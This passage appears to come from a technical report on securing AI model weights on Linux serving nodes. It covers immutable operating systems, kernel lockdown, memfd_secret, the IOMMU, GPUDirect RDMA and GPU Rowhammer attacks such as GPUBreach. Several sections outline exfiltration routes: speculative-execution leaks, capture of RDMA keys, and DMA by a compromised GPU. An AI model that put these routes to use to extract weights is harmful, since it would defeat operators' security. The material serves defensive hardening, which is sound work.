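Talos Linux, from Sidero Labs, has no SSH server or shell and no equivalent of the admin container. Administrators authenticate to its API with a certificate and send requests such as "restart this service". Anyone whose certificate has the administrator role can still copy files off the node through the API, including any decrypted weights that a start-up script leaves in a file, much as they could over SSH. A more limited role can list files but not read them, which is enough for most monitoring.

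Flatcar and Container-Optimized OS protect system files similarly but let administrators log in normally. Flatcar applies dm-verity to the partition that holds system programs, while its configuration directories stay writable and keep changes across restarts. Container-Optimized OS verifies its whole root filesystem. Both prevent an intruder from replacing system programs on disk, but neither restricts a root shell more than an ordinary distribution does.

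### GPU drivers and the cost of a fixed image

GPU drivers are the hardest part of this design because they run in the kernel and change often. AWS's *Build a custom Bottlerocket AMI variant for Amazon EKS* describes a case where the ready-made images contain NVIDIA driver 580, but AWS's G7 machines need version 595 or later. On an ordinary node, an engineer would install the new driver, but with Bottlerocket the operator has to define a new variant, build the image and replace the nodes. Builds after the first take three to five minutes on a 32-core machine.

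The same inputs always produce the same image, so a second team can rebuild it and compare the results before anyone signs it. The operator has to protect the signing keys, because official updates don't apply to custom images. Anyone who steals those keys can produce an image that every node accepts.

Drivers can also conflict with lockdown. Cressey reported in July 2023 that most Bottlerocket variants ran lockdown in integrity mode, but the NVIDIA variants left it off because they had to load unsigned modules. Root on these GPU nodes could load its own code into the kernel despite the verified disk and enforced SELinux policy. A general feature list may not apply to the GPU version, so operators should check the lockdown level on their own release.

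Talos avoids the conflict by building the NVIDIA modules together with the kernel. The build signs them with a temporary key and then discards the key, so root can't find it on the node and misuse it. For Google's managed Kubernetes service, Google Cloud's *Configure secure kernel module loading* describes a choice between a policy that requires Google's signature on modules from outside the standard kernel source and one that accepts any module.

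### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The strictest published design is Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. Apple built them without a remote shell or interactive debugging, even for its own staff during an outage. Only log entries and measurements in formats Apple specified and reviewed in advance can leave a node.

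Each node can run only code on an approved list, which Apple signs for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list so that nothing can change it while the node is running. These restrictions also rule out code that a program generates as it runs. Apple checks model files with the same kind of hash tree that protects the operating system.

Apple also records every production image in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. A user's device encrypts a request only for nodes that can prove they run a logged image. Apple could still add a harmful image to the log, but researchers could then find it.

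Apple designed these measures mainly to protect users' requests from its own administrators. They also protect weights on the node, since an administrator without a shell cannot copy those either. Other operators would struggle to reproduce the full design. Apple can do without third-party drivers and general-purpose tools because it makes the chips, the operating system and the serving software.

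### Insiders, persistence and drift

A system without a shell mainly hinders people who already have legitimate access. An engineer who could once log in to a serving node and copy a 140 GB directory now has to start a special container or pod, which requires another permission and leaves a record. A stolen SSH key no longer works. Enabling the admin container on every node for convenience removes most of this benefit, so teams need controlled emergency access.

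The read-only image also prevents an intruder from making lasting changes to system files. AWS cites a 2019 flaw in runc that let a malicious container overwrite runc on the host, which fails if the root filesystem is read-only. In Bottlerocket, the configuration directory /etc exists only in memory, so changes there disappear at the next restart. AWS suggests replacing nodes regularly, which can remove even an attacker who has compromised the kernel.

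Drift is the gradual buildup of small differences between nodes that should be identical. Engineers often weaken a setting while debugging and forget to restore it. For example, they may set ptrace_scope to 0, as NVIDIA advises for its GPU debugger, and leave it there. On an immutable node, a restart discards edits to the configuration file, but settings made through the API persist, so the operator should still compare them with the intended values.

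These guarantees do not cover the serving program. Bottlerocket's chain of trust covers the system only until containers start, and vLLM runs in a container whose image is stored on a separate, writable partition. Bottlerocket's *Restricted Filesystem* explains that SELinux, not dm-verity, protects this partition. In AWS's test, SELinux blocked root in a privileged container from deleting a stored image layer. But the FAQ notes that a user with enough privilege can change the labels SELinux relies on. An attacker who alters the serving image, or who can tell Kubernetes to run a different one, can return after every restart.

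### An attacker already inside the server

Suppose an attacker sends the example node a malformed request that exploits a flaw in the serving software and runs code in one of the eight workers. That worker already has its 17.5 GB share of the weights in HBM, permission to use the GPU and a network connection. The injected code can use the GPU driver to copy these weights to main memory and then try to send them out. The read-only image does not prevent this because none of it requires a shell, a new program or a change to the disk.

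An attacker who does want to type commands can probably do so in a container, because removing the shell from the host doesn't remove it from the containers, and many images include one. Operators can build an image without a shell, but vLLM is mostly written in Python and needs the Python interpreter. The interpreter can open files, start network connections and make system calls, so it is almost as useful to an attacker as a shell.

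### Rules on what may execute

dm-verity protects the files on one partition but does not stop root from running a program stored elsewhere, such as in a temporary directory. Linux has separate mechanisms for controlling execution:

| Mechanism | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| IPE (Integrity Policy Enforcement) | allows files to run according to where they come from, such as a dm-verity partition with a trusted signature | needs a design in which all legitimate programs come from such places |
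| fs-verity | protects a single file with its own hash tree and makes it read-only | does not itself decide which files may run |
| IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) | hashes a file before use, checks it against a stored hash or signature, and can log the result | hashes the entire file, which is slow for very large libraries |

IPE suits immutable systems best, because one rule can cover the whole image. It has been in the standard kernel since version 6.12. fs-verity is useful where files sit on a writable partition, as container images do. IPE or IMA can then require a particular fs-verity hash before a file runs. CentOS describes a related method in AutoSD, its distribution for cars, which verifies individual files in the root filesystem with a public key stored in the signed start-up files.

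With such a rule, an intruder who downloads a compiled tool to the node can't start it. Scripts are harder to control. When someone runs `python3 script.py`, the kernel checks the Python interpreter, which the policy allows, and Python then reads the script as ordinary data. Since version 6.14, Linux has let an interpreter check with the kernel whether a script would pass the execution rules, but this helps only with interpreters that make the check and refuse scripts that fail it.

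These mechanisms also check files, whereas the code injected into the worker exists only in memory. SELinux can forbid a program to create new executable memory, but that breaks software that compiles code as it runs. vLLM compiles GPU code at start-up. No Linux execution rule covers code running on the GPU.

### The SL5 draft's control CM-7(5)

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies an execution allow-list to every system that handles the most valuable weights. Its control CM-7(5) builds on an existing NIST requirement to list the authorised programs, block all others and review the list regularly. The draft applies this inside Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of the network for training, serving, fine-tuning and interpretability research. All code there must pass testing suited to an attack by a state, and the operator must sign it before deployment.

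The control also bans interactive coding environments from the enclaves, which would rule out the notebooks where researchers often load a model, try a few lines of code and look at the result. An interpretability researcher would have to submit each new experiment for testing and signing, a serious drawback in work that depends on quick trial and error.

Outside the enclaves, AI models can write and run their own research experiments on confined machines with few privileges, even if nobody has fully reviewed the code. Thiergart and colleagues want this arrangement to keep research moving without giving unreviewed code access to the weights.

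The control does not specify how to treat an interpreter such as Python inside an enclave. If the allow-list covers Python but not the scripts it reads, an attacker could run almost anything. An operator would need to put every script and library in the signed image and prevent the interpreter from accepting code from anywhere else.

Signed code can still do harm because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. As one remedy, they suggest limiting the accelerator to larger, fixed programs that the operator has checked for this risk. They also require a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving each enclave, in case the other defences fail. At one megabit per second, for instance, sending the example model's 140 GB would take about 13 days.

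## Can weights be hidden from the kernel itself?

The protections described so far rely on the kernel refusing certain requests, so they do nothing against a flaw that makes the kernel read memory for an attacker. Linux can limit the damage from such a flaw by removing chosen pages from the direct map, which leaves the kernel without its usual address for them. Since Linux 5.14, released in 2021, ordinary programs have been able to request this with the memfd_secret system call. This works well for the key that decrypts the weights, but not for the weights themselves, which normally have to pass through ordinary memory to reach a GPU.

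### Why one read flaw exposes the whole node

In the direct map, a page's address is its position in physical memory plus a fixed offset. An attacker who can make the kernel read from any address they choose can therefore read nearly all of main memory, much as root can through an unrestricted /proc/kcore. Corbet (2026), in *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map*, adds that the direct map is vulnerable to speculative-execution attacks, which don't need an ordinary kernel bug.

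To save time, a CPU guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded leaves traces in its caches. Jackman, in *Address Space Isolation*, outlines how an attacker can use this:

1. A program or virtual machine under the attacker's control trains the CPU's branch predictor, the part that does the guessing, to guess wrongly.
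2. The kernel runs, for example to handle a system call. The CPU follows the wrong guess and briefly loads secret data.
3. The attacker's program runs again and infers the data from the traces, typically by timing its own memory accesses.

No permission check applies because the kernel never formally made the read. On the example node, the attacker could be a compromised logging sidecar with its own account and no capabilities.

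Such leaks tend to be slow. At an illustrative 10 KB per second, copying the 140 GB of weights would take about 162 days, but a 32-byte key would take a few milliseconds once the attacker had found it.

Brendan Jackman, a Google engineer who works on kernel defences against these attacks, doubts that chip makers will end them. In *Let's merge ASI*, his slides for a December 2025 talk, he argued that new CPUs make it harder to steer another program's predictions, but that the problem has no complete solution even in theory (Jackman, 2025).

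### How memfd_secret hides a page

Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)* describes the call, which a program uses as follows:

1. The program calls memfd_secret and receives a file descriptor for an empty file that exists only in memory.
2. It sets the file's size and maps the file into its own address space.
3. When the program first touches a page of the file, the kernel allocates the page, removes it from the direct map and adds it to the program's page tables.
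4. When the program releases the page, the kernel clears it and returns it to the direct map.

Only processes that hold the file descriptor can map the pages. Child processes inherit the descriptor, and it stays open when a process launches a new program unless the caller sets a flag to close it. The kernel never writes the pages to swap, and it does not hibernate while any secret file exists. Rapoport explained when he proposed the call that the kernel also never moves the pages, because moving a page could expose its contents.

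The kernel also excludes secret pages from get_user_pages, a group of functions that look up the physical pages behind a program's addresses. ptrace, /proc/PID/mem and process_vm_readv rely on these functions, so they cannot read secret memory directly. /proc/kcore and BPF's kernel-memory helper rely on the direct map, so they should lose access too. This makes secret memory particularly useful on a node in lockdown's integrity mode, which leaves /proc/kcore and the BPF helper open to root.

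The call has been on by default since Linux 6.5. On some Arm configurations, it used to report success without removing anything from the direct map. Kernels with a fix from October 2024 return an error instead, so operators of Arm nodes should check that their kernel includes the fix.

### Why a GPU cannot load from secret memory

Before a GPU can read a program's main memory by DMA, its driver normally has to find and pin the physical pages with get_user_pages. Secret memory refuses this, so weights held there need an extra copy:

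1. The serving program decrypts a portion of the weights into secret memory.
2. The CPU copies that portion into an ordinary pinned buffer.
3. The GPU reads the buffer.

The buffer is in the direct map, where an attacker can read it through a kernel read flaw. A 64 MB buffer exposes at most 64 MB at any moment, but all 140 GB of weights pass through it in about 2,200 refills. The program could keep the exposure just as small without secret memory by decrypting each portion straight into the buffer and clearing the buffer at the end. For weights going to a GPU, secret memory adds a copy while removing almost no risk.

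Loading weights from disk has a similar problem. Direct I/O avoids the page cache, but it has to pin the program's pages, which secret memory does not allow. Ordinary reads go through the page cache, which is harmless only if the files are still encrypted at that point.

Secret memory also has no effect on the copy of the weights in HBM.

### What hiding 140 GB would cost

The kernel builds the direct map from the largest pages it can, partly so that each address translation cached in the CPU's small translation lookaside buffer (TLB) covers more memory. memfd_secret works in 4 KB pages, so the kernel has to split the large ones.

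| Page size | Entries needed to map 140 GB |
|---|---|
| 1 GB | 131 |
| 2 MB | about 66,800 |
| 4 KB | about 34.2 million |

At 8 bytes each, 34.2 million entries take up 273 MB in the serving program's page tables. The split direct map needs at least another 273 MB.

Kernel developers worried for years that splitting the direct map would slow the whole machine. Rapoport (2021), in *mm*, the cover letter for the memfd_secret patches, cited an Intel report that found "no compelling evidence" that 1 GB pages had to be the only choice. According to Corbet, Rapoport's later measurements showed a smaller effect than some had feared, though developers still prefer to avoid splitting the map. This evidence persuaded them to turn memfd_secret on by default in 2023. They also expected the limit on locked memory to keep its use small, but that would not hold for a program that hid 140 GB.

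Flushing the TLB adds a larger overhead. After removing a page from the direct map, the kernel has to make every CPU discard its old translation, because a CPU that keeps it can still reach the page. In a May 2026 exchange (Price 2026, in *mm*), the developer Vlastimil Babka explained that the kernel assumes the direct map never changes, so it doesn't flush these translations when it frees ordinary pages. memfd_secret flushes as it hands out each page, which means about 34 million flushes for the example model. At an assumed five microseconds each, they would add nearly three minutes to a load that the disks could supply in under six seconds.

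Secret memory also counts towards the process's limit on locked memory, RLIMIT_MEMLOCK. The default on recent kernels is 8 MB, or 2,048 pages, so the operator would have to raise it about 16,700-fold to fit the weights. Torvalds had feared that people would ask for secret memory without understanding the consequences, but admitted that he had missed this limit (Torvalds, 2021, in *mm*). A 32-byte key needs one page and one flush, and fits easily within the default.

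### What root can still do

The developers disagreed about how much memfd_secret protects against root. James Bottomley, who worked on the patches, said the aim was to make it completely secure against a root user trying to extract the secret. His team had demonstrated that the debugger gdb could extract secrets from ordinary memory but not from secret memory.

Kees Cook replied with a demonstration in which he attached gdb to a process and made it read and print its own secret. He pointed out that process_vm_readv already requires permission to attach, so anyone able to use it could do this with little extra effort. He asked whether clearing the dumpable flag would give the same protection. Root can override that flag, so a node that relies on secret memory also needs ptrace_scope set to 3 or an equivalent SELinux rule.

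BPF is another exception. The kernel's ordinary function for copying from a program's addresses uses that program's page tables, which still map the secret pages, as Bottomley confirmed when Cook asked. BPF's user-memory helper works similarly, so a tracing program running in the serving process's context should be able to copy a key from secret memory. The manual page's statement that programs can't pass pointers to secret memory to system calls is therefore too strong to rely on as a defence.

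Root may also try to reach the memory through a second kernel. David Hildenbrand, a memory-management developer, noted that a crash kernel has its own direct map, without the gaps, and could save the secret to disk if the dump includes user pages. Bottomley thought this would hardly be stealthy. Nick Kossifidis warned that nobody can guarantee that code to clear the secrets will run reliably after the kernel has failed. Hildenbrand pointed out that some virtual machines keep their memory contents through a reboot, so a kernel started with different boot settings might find secrets left there.

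| Route to a key in secret memory | Does it still work? | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel read flaw that uses the direct map | no | secret memory itself |
| /proc/kcore, or BPF reads of kernel memory | no | secret memory itself |
| Reading with ptrace or process_vm_readv | no | secret memory itself |
| A debugger that makes the process read its own memory | yes | ptrace_scope at 3 |
| BPF reads of user memory | probably | a fixed set of reviewed BPF programs |
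| Kernel crash dump | possibly | no memory reserved for kdump |
| Restart with altered boot settings | possibly, on some virtual machines | a verified boot, including the command line |
| Code running in the kernel | yes | nothing on the node's own CPU and kernel |

### What an attacker in the kernel can still do

The protection depends on how much control a kernel flaw gives an attacker. An attacker who can only read through the direct map can't reach the page, because its entry is missing. If the flaw allows writes to kernel memory, the attacker may be able to alter the page tables and restore the entry. For this reason, Cook considered page tables more important to protect than user secrets, and expected attackers to concentrate on them as other routes closed.

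Bottomley described an intermediate case, in which an attacker strings together fragments of the kernel's own code. He said attackers usually manage one or two fragments. Reading ordinary memory can take just one, but reading secret memory takes at least three, because the attacker must find the physical page, map it and then read it.

An attacker who can run arbitrary code in the kernel can map memfd_secret pages again, a situation that mb (2021), in a reader's comment on LWN's *memfd_secret() in 5.14*, called "game over". According to the manual page, memfd_secret makes secrets much harder to extract but does not guarantee complete protection. On a rented virtual machine, it changes only the guest kernel's direct map, so the host can still read the pages.

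### Keeping a decryption key in secret memory

Secret memory was intended for cryptographic keys from the start. Rapoport's cover letter describes a demonstration library that redirects memory allocations in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, to secret memory, so programs gain the protection without code changes.

A serving program needs more care, because one stray copy of the key in ordinary memory removes the protection. The key usually arrives over an encrypted connection, and the library that decrypts the traffic may leave a copy in an ordinary buffer. vLLM's Python code may also make copies that the programmer can't reliably erase. A small helper written in a lower-level language can receive the key, decrypt the files and keep everything derived from the key in secret memory. It can erase the key once loading ends, which shortens the exposure from weeks to minutes.

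None of this helps if the kernel decrypts the disk, because the disk key then sits in the kernel's own memory.

### Address-space isolation

Address-space isolation tries to protect all user data from speculative leaks, without asking programs to request it. The kernel already separates its page tables from those of user programs to stop Meltdown, a speculative-execution attack disclosed in 2018. Address-space isolation would also separate the kernel from most of the data it holds:

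1. The kernel handles most system calls with page tables that leave out user data.
2. If it needs some of that data, the access causes a page fault, and the kernel switches to its full page tables.
3. During the switch, it clears the CPU state that an attacker could have manipulated or could later read.

Jackman argues that the switches are rare enough to add little overhead, and that one mechanism could replace many separate fixes. He cites VMSCAPE, a 2025 attack from a virtual machine against the program that manages it. His design would have cleared the branch predictor when execution switched from the guest to that program, so it would have blocked the attack before anyone discovered it.

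The mechanism suits weights better than memfd_secret does, since the pages stay in the kernel's full page tables and the GPU driver should still be able to pin them. But it protects against less. If flawed kernel code actually reads the data, rather than loading it speculatively, the resulting page fault switches the kernel to its full page tables and the read succeeds. Corbet describes a stricter possibility that would give wider access only to the code that needs it.

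Performance has been the main obstacle. Kernel developers told Jackman in 2024 that they weren't interested in a version that protected only against virtual machines. In *Address Space Isolation is ready*, Jackman (2025) writes that the version he then built to cover ordinary processes "performed very badly", especially for programs that read files. He has since shared what he describes as an early prototype, which he says fixes this.

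### A pool of pages the kernel has already unmapped

Jackman's more immediate proposal would make memory outside the direct map fast to allocate (Jackman 2026, *mm*, third version, 26 July). The kernel would remove whole blocks from the direct map, rather than single pages, and keep a pool of unmapped pages. A program could take a page from the pool without a TLB flush, and removing whole blocks would leave most of the direct map in large pages.

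The kernel sometimes needs to access such a page, for example to fill it with zeros. For this, Jackman proposes the "mermap" (short for ephemeral mapping), which maps a page briefly and only in the current process's address space. Other processes can't leak the page while it is mapped there, but the current process might, through a CPU side channel. The kernel must therefore use the mermap only for data that the current process is allowed to see.

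Jackman tested an earlier version with Firecracker, AWS's program for running small virtual machines, and measured how long it took to fill a guest's memory. He ran each configuration 30 times:

| Configuration | Mean time to fill guest memory |
|---|---|
| Removing guest pages from the direct map without the pool | 1.04 s |
| The same with the pool and the mermap | 313 ms |
| Without the pool, skipping TLB flushes | 326 ms |

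The pool cut the time by 70 per cent and matched the version without flushes, apart from a small difference that Jackman attributes to noise. He used the version without flushes as an upper bound on performance. An earlier patch offered the simpler option of skipping the flushes, but the x86 developer Dave Hansen called that "a massive can of worms" (quoted in Jackman, 2025).

The July version also converts memfd_secret to the new pool. That would remove most of the three minutes of flushing estimated above, but a GPU still couldn't read the memory directly.

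### Removing guest memory from the host's direct map

The Firecracker test used a related set of patches that lets a host hide a virtual machine's memory from the host's own kernel. The patches build on guest_memfd, a kind of memory file for virtual machines that programs on the host normally can't map. Roy (2026) explains in *KVM* that, with the new option, the host kernel removes the guest's pages from its direct map and restores them only when it frees them. Kalyazin says this gives the same protection as memfd_secret, including against speculative attacks through kernel code.

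KVM, the Linux hypervisor, still needs to reach some of the guest's memory to emulate devices. According to Corbet, the patches map that memory into the host process that runs the guest. A different guest that uses a speculative-execution attack on the kernel can't reach it there.

Confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts, could benefit too. KVM maintainer Sean Christopherson pointed out that these machines deliberately share some unencrypted memory with the host, which the patches could protect from other guests.

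None of this work had entered the standard kernel when Corbet reported on it in March 2026, although the guest-memory patches had circulated since July 2024. Corbet listed three obstacles: fragmentation of the direct map, the cost of flushing, and developers' reluctance to let KVM, which can be a loadable module, change the direct map.

Takahiro Itazuri of Amazon took over the guest-memory patches in May and planned to split them between the memory-management and KVM developers (Stoakes, 2026, *Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*). In July, Stoakes agreed to Jackman's suggestion to add the page pool first, with memfd_secret as its only user, and the guest-memory option afterwards (Stoakes, 2026, *KVM*). Jackman disliked that his plan would temporarily add complexity to speed up a feature "which nobody cares about". The version he posted two weeks later was still a proposal under review,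 so operators should plan to use memfd_secret until a released kernel includes the rest.

Even if the guest-memory option is merged, it may not suit GPU servers. Roy (2026), in *mm*, states that the kernel will reject this memory everywhere it rejects secret memory today. A host that gives a virtual machine direct use of a GPU normally pins the guest's memory so that the GPU can reach it. Unless developers provide another way to do this, the kernel would refuse to pin the memory, the same restriction that keeps weights out of memfd_secret.

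## Can a GPU or network card read memory that the CPU protects?

GPUs and network cards read main memory by DMA, which bypasses the kernel's permission checks, mandatory access control and even memfd_secret. On an ordinary server, only the IOMMU limits which addresses a device can reach. Many AI nodes run with the IOMMU off or in a mode that restricts nothing, partly for speed and partly because of how GPUs exchange data with the network.

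### Why the kernel's rules do not bind a device

A DMA transfer involves no system call, so the ptrace check, SELinux and file permissions do not apply. It also bypasses the CPU's page tables, which private address spaces and secret memory depend on. The device sends a read request containing an address, and the memory controller returns the data without involving any program on the CPU.

Normally the driver tells the device which addresses to use, and the kernel refuses drivers' requests to pin secret pages. An attacker who controls the device, for example through a firmware flaw, can choose the addresses directly. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a compromised GPU can then reach all of main memory if there is no IOMMU. That includes any decrypted weight files and their key. With an IOMMU, the GPU can reach only the memory that its driver has set aside for it.

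### How the IOMMU checks a transfer

In its full, "translated" mode, the IOMMU gives devices their own page tables:

1. The driver asks the kernel to prepare a buffer for a device.
2. The kernel picks an address for the device to use and adds an entry to the device's page tables. The entry points to the buffer's physical page and records whether the device may read it, write it or both.
3. The driver passes this address to the device.
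4. The device sends its request. The IOMMU identifies the device by its position on the PCIe bus and looks up the address. If it finds no valid entry, it blocks the request and reports a fault.
5. When the transfer ends, the kernel deletes the entry and tells the IOMMU to discard any cached copy of it, a step called invalidation.

The IOMMU works in whole pages, so a device with permission to read a 500-byte buffer can usually read the rest of its 4 KB page. Linux can prevent this by copying small buffers to separate pages, but does so only for devices it treats as untrusted, typically those on external ports.

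Linux offers four main settings:

| Setting | What a hostile device can read in main memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU off | everything | none |
| Passthrough | everything | almost none |
| Translated, deferred invalidation | its current buffers, and possibly some released in the last 10 milliseconds or so | address lookups, occasional invalidation |
| Translated, strict invalidation | its current buffers | address lookups, and an invalidation for every release |

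In passthrough mode, the IOMMU is on, but devices that the host itself uses can access all of physical memory. The host can still use the IOMMU to confine a device that it assigns to a virtual machine. Operators can check the mode under /sys/kernel/iommu_groups, where the type "identity" means passthrough. Root can change the mode by editing the boot parameters, so the setting belongs in the signed command line.

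On a rented virtual machine, the provider uses address translation to keep the customer's GPU from reaching other customers' memory. The GPU can normally still reach all of its own guest's memory, including every copy of the weights there, unless the provider also gives the guest a virtual IOMMU.

### What translation costs

A network card running at 400 gigabits per second moves 50 GB each second. If its driver prepared and released each 4 KB page separately, the kernel would handle about 12 million pages per second. Assuming each invalidation takes one microsecond, strict mode would keep about 12 CPU cores busy with invalidations. With 2 MB pages, the kernel would handle about 24,000 pages per second, and invalidations would take 2.4 per cent of one core.

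Deferred invalidation avoids most of this work by clearing the IOMMU's cache in batches. Until a batch is cleared, a device may still be able to read a page that the kernel has already given to another program.

Training and serving software usually prepares large buffers once and reuses them for the whole job, so it triggers few invalidations. Address lookups still add delay when the IOMMU's cache lacks an entry, because the hardware has to read several levels of page tables from main memory before it can forward the request. Large pages make this less frequent. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to use passthrough for AI workloads than for servers that handle many small network packets, and operators should measure the difference with their own jobs.

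Some nodes lack protection because the IOMMU is off by default, without anyone having chosen speed over security. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes this default as common on Ubuntu, and press coverage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes it as the default in firmware settings too. Defaults vary between servers, so an operator has to check both the firmware and the running kernel.

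### Traffic that never reaches the IOMMU

The IOMMU sits at the CPU's end of the PCIe bus. AI servers often connect several GPUs and network cards to one PCIe switch, which can pass requests directly from one device to another, bypassing the IOMMU. Many switches support PCIe access control services (ACS), which can force these requests to go through the IOMMU first.

If the kernel cannot rely on ACS to separate devices, it puts them in the same IOMMU group and applies one mode to the whole group. A host that assigns one of these devices to a virtual machine therefore has to treat the group as a unit.

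Operators who use GPUDirect often turn off ACS redirection, since sending traffic between devices through the CPU can reduce bandwidth. A compromised network card can then read whatever the GPUs next to it expose on the bus, even if the IOMMU protects main memory. The operator may accept this risk on a node that runs one company's model, but on a host shared between customers, turning off redirection could let one customer's device reach another's.

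Administrators commonly turn off ACS with a script that writes to the switch's configuration registers after start-up, but kernel lockdown blocks those writes in both of its modes. A kernel boot parameter can instead turn off redirection for chosen devices, which puts the exception in the verified boot configuration.

Address translation services (ATS) weaken the check in another way. A device with ATS gets a translation from the IOMMU in advance, stores it, and marks its later requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally lets these through without looking up the address again. This speeds up transfers, and on suitable hardware it lets devices exchange data directly while other requests still go through the IOMMU's check. But a device with hostile firmware could mark any address as translated. Linux keeps ATS off for untrusted devices, but it usually treats built-in GPUs and network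 cards as trusted. An operator who doesn't need ATS can disable it at boot.

### How GPUDirect RDMA works

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write memory on another machine without involving that machine's CPU. With GPUDirect RDMA, the memory can be a GPU's HBM. A transfer works as follows:

1. The GPU exposes a window onto its memory as a range of PCIe addresses. On data-centre GPUs, the window can be large enough to cover all of HBM.
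2. A program allocates GPU memory and asks to register part of it with the network card. The network driver obtains the matching PCIe addresses from the GPU driver, which pins the memory.
3. The network card records the range and the permitted operations, and returns a local key and a remote key.
4. The program sends the address and the remote key to a program on another machine, and the two set up an RDMA connection.
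5. The other machine's card sends a read request containing the address, the length and the remote key.
6. The local card checks that the key is valid, that the range and operation are allowed, and that the connection and the memory belong to the same protection domain, a grouping that the program created. It then reads HBM over PCIe and sends out the data.

The original form of this mechanism works only if every device sees the same physical addresses, so the IOMMU must be off or in passthrough mode. This requirement is a stronger reason than speed for AI clusters to use those settings. A newer Linux interface, dma-buf, lets the kernel prepare the GPU's addresses for the network card as it does for main memory. This can work with IOMMU translation if the drivers and the server support it, so operators need to test it on their own hardware.

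Steps 5 and 6 use none of the node's CPU time and involve no system call, so SELinux has nothing to check and an eBPF-based monitoring agent has no event to record. At 50 GB per second, a single card could send the 17.5 GB on one GPU in 0.35 seconds, or all 140 GB in 2.8 seconds.

### Who can register memory, and what protects the keys

Any process that can open the RDMA device files can register memory, and many installations let every account open them. A process can register only memory in its own address space, so a compromised logging sidecar can't register a worker's weights. An attacker who is running code inside the worker, or who can attach to it with ptrace, can register them.

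Ordinary serving doesn't require the weights to be registered. The software registers them, for instance, when nodes copy a model from one another at start-up or when a training job sends new weights directly to serving nodes. Some communication software also registers whole memory pools to avoid repeated registration, and a pool may include weights that nobody meant to share.

The remote key offers limited protection because it is only 32 bits long and each read request carries it in plaintext. The standard RDMA protocols do not encrypt packets or authenticate them cryptographically, so someone who can observe the network can read both the key and the data. The programs usually exchange keys over an ordinary network connection, often without authentication, because their developers assumed a private network.

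Some of Linux's RDMA storage drivers have an option that creates a single remote key for all physical memory, so the driver doesn't have to register each buffer. If the IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode, the key gives the storage server access to all of the node's main memory. The kernel logs a warning when a driver uses such a key. Operators should leave the option off on nodes that hold model weights.

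### What a badly segmented RDMA network exposes

Operators divide RDMA networks so that only machines in the same job can reach one another. InfiniBand networks use partitions, while Ethernet networks use virtual networks and access rules in the switches. Jain and colleagues write that another customer's virtual machine could reach a model through badly segmented RDMA regions without sharing hardware with the victim. They cite the XZ Utils backdoor, hidden in a widely used compression package, as an example of how an attacker could enter an otherwise isolated host.

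Suppose the example node registers its weights so that new nodes can copy them, and an attacker takes over a monitoring server on the same network. If the key exchange accepts any machine that connects, the attacker can pose as a new node, obtain the keys and read all eight shares. No program on the serving node does anything unusual, though counters on the network cards and switches would show the traffic. If the switches block the monitoring server, its requests never reach the node.

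The attacker in this example can read only registered memory. Operators can reduce the exposure by registering the weights only during a copy, granting remote reads but not writes, and authenticating the key exchange. Containers that don't use the RDMA network don't need its device files. Encrypting the traffic between nodes stops eavesdroppers, but not a machine that obtained the key through the normal exchange.

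### From malicious peripherals to GPU Rowhammer

Security researchers once associated DMA attacks mainly with someone plugging in a device. In 2019, the Thunderclap project attached a custom-built peripheral to a computer and exploited flaws in how the system handled it to take control of the operating system, even with the IOMMU on. Thunderspy, a related attack, required physical access to replace a controller's firmware. In 2026, researchers showed that an ordinary program could use a GPU already in the machine for a similar attack.

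The 2026 attacks use Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, including bits in someone else's memory. *GPUHammer*, published in 2025, was the first to do this on a discrete GPU, but it used the flips only to damage a model's accuracy. The 2026 attacks flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which NVIDIA GPUs store in their own memory. Each page table entry records whether an address lies in GPU memory or main memory, so an attacker who controls the page tables can direct the GPU to read either.

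| Attack | Cards with bit flips | What an unprivileged GPU program gained | Did the IOMMU protect the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | nearly all RTX A6000 cards tested | read and write access to all GPU and main memory | yes |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | the same, with a root shell on the RTX 3060 machine | yes |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | read and write access to all GPU memory, then a root shell on the host | no |

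In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations and produced an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank, 64 times as many as *GPUHammer*. According to coverage quoted by Schneier, GeForge produced 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the RTX A6000. Wan reports in *GeForge* that a single flip was enough to gain full read and write access to GPU memory, and that the attack could then reach host memory when no IOMMU was active. The GPUThor paper likewise reports that the GDDRHammer and GeForge researchers ran their host attacks with the IOMMU disabled.

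GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on because it attacked memory that the IOMMU has to leave open to the GPU. The GPU driver shares buffers in main memory with the GPU to exchange messages. Normally only trusted components inside the GPU write there, so the driver used many of the values without checking them. Lin and colleagues forged messages that made the driver corrupt its own kernel memory, and then became root. They found dozens of places where the driver wrongly trusted these values, and the host part of the attack worked on driver versions from 545 to 580. The IOMMU therefore prevented direct access to all main memory and limited the attacker to exploiting flaws in the driver, which its developers can fix by checking each message.

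The IOMMU does not protect weights in the GPU's own memory, and the GPUBreach attack also read an LLM's weights directly from there. All these attacks require running code on the GPU. On a serving node that runs only the operator's software, an attacker would first have to break into a worker, which already gives access to that worker's 17.5 GB. An attack on the host could extend the theft to all 140 GB. The risk is much greater where several customers share a GPU, since one customer's program could read another's model without breaking into anything.

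### Results on HBM and NVIDIA's response

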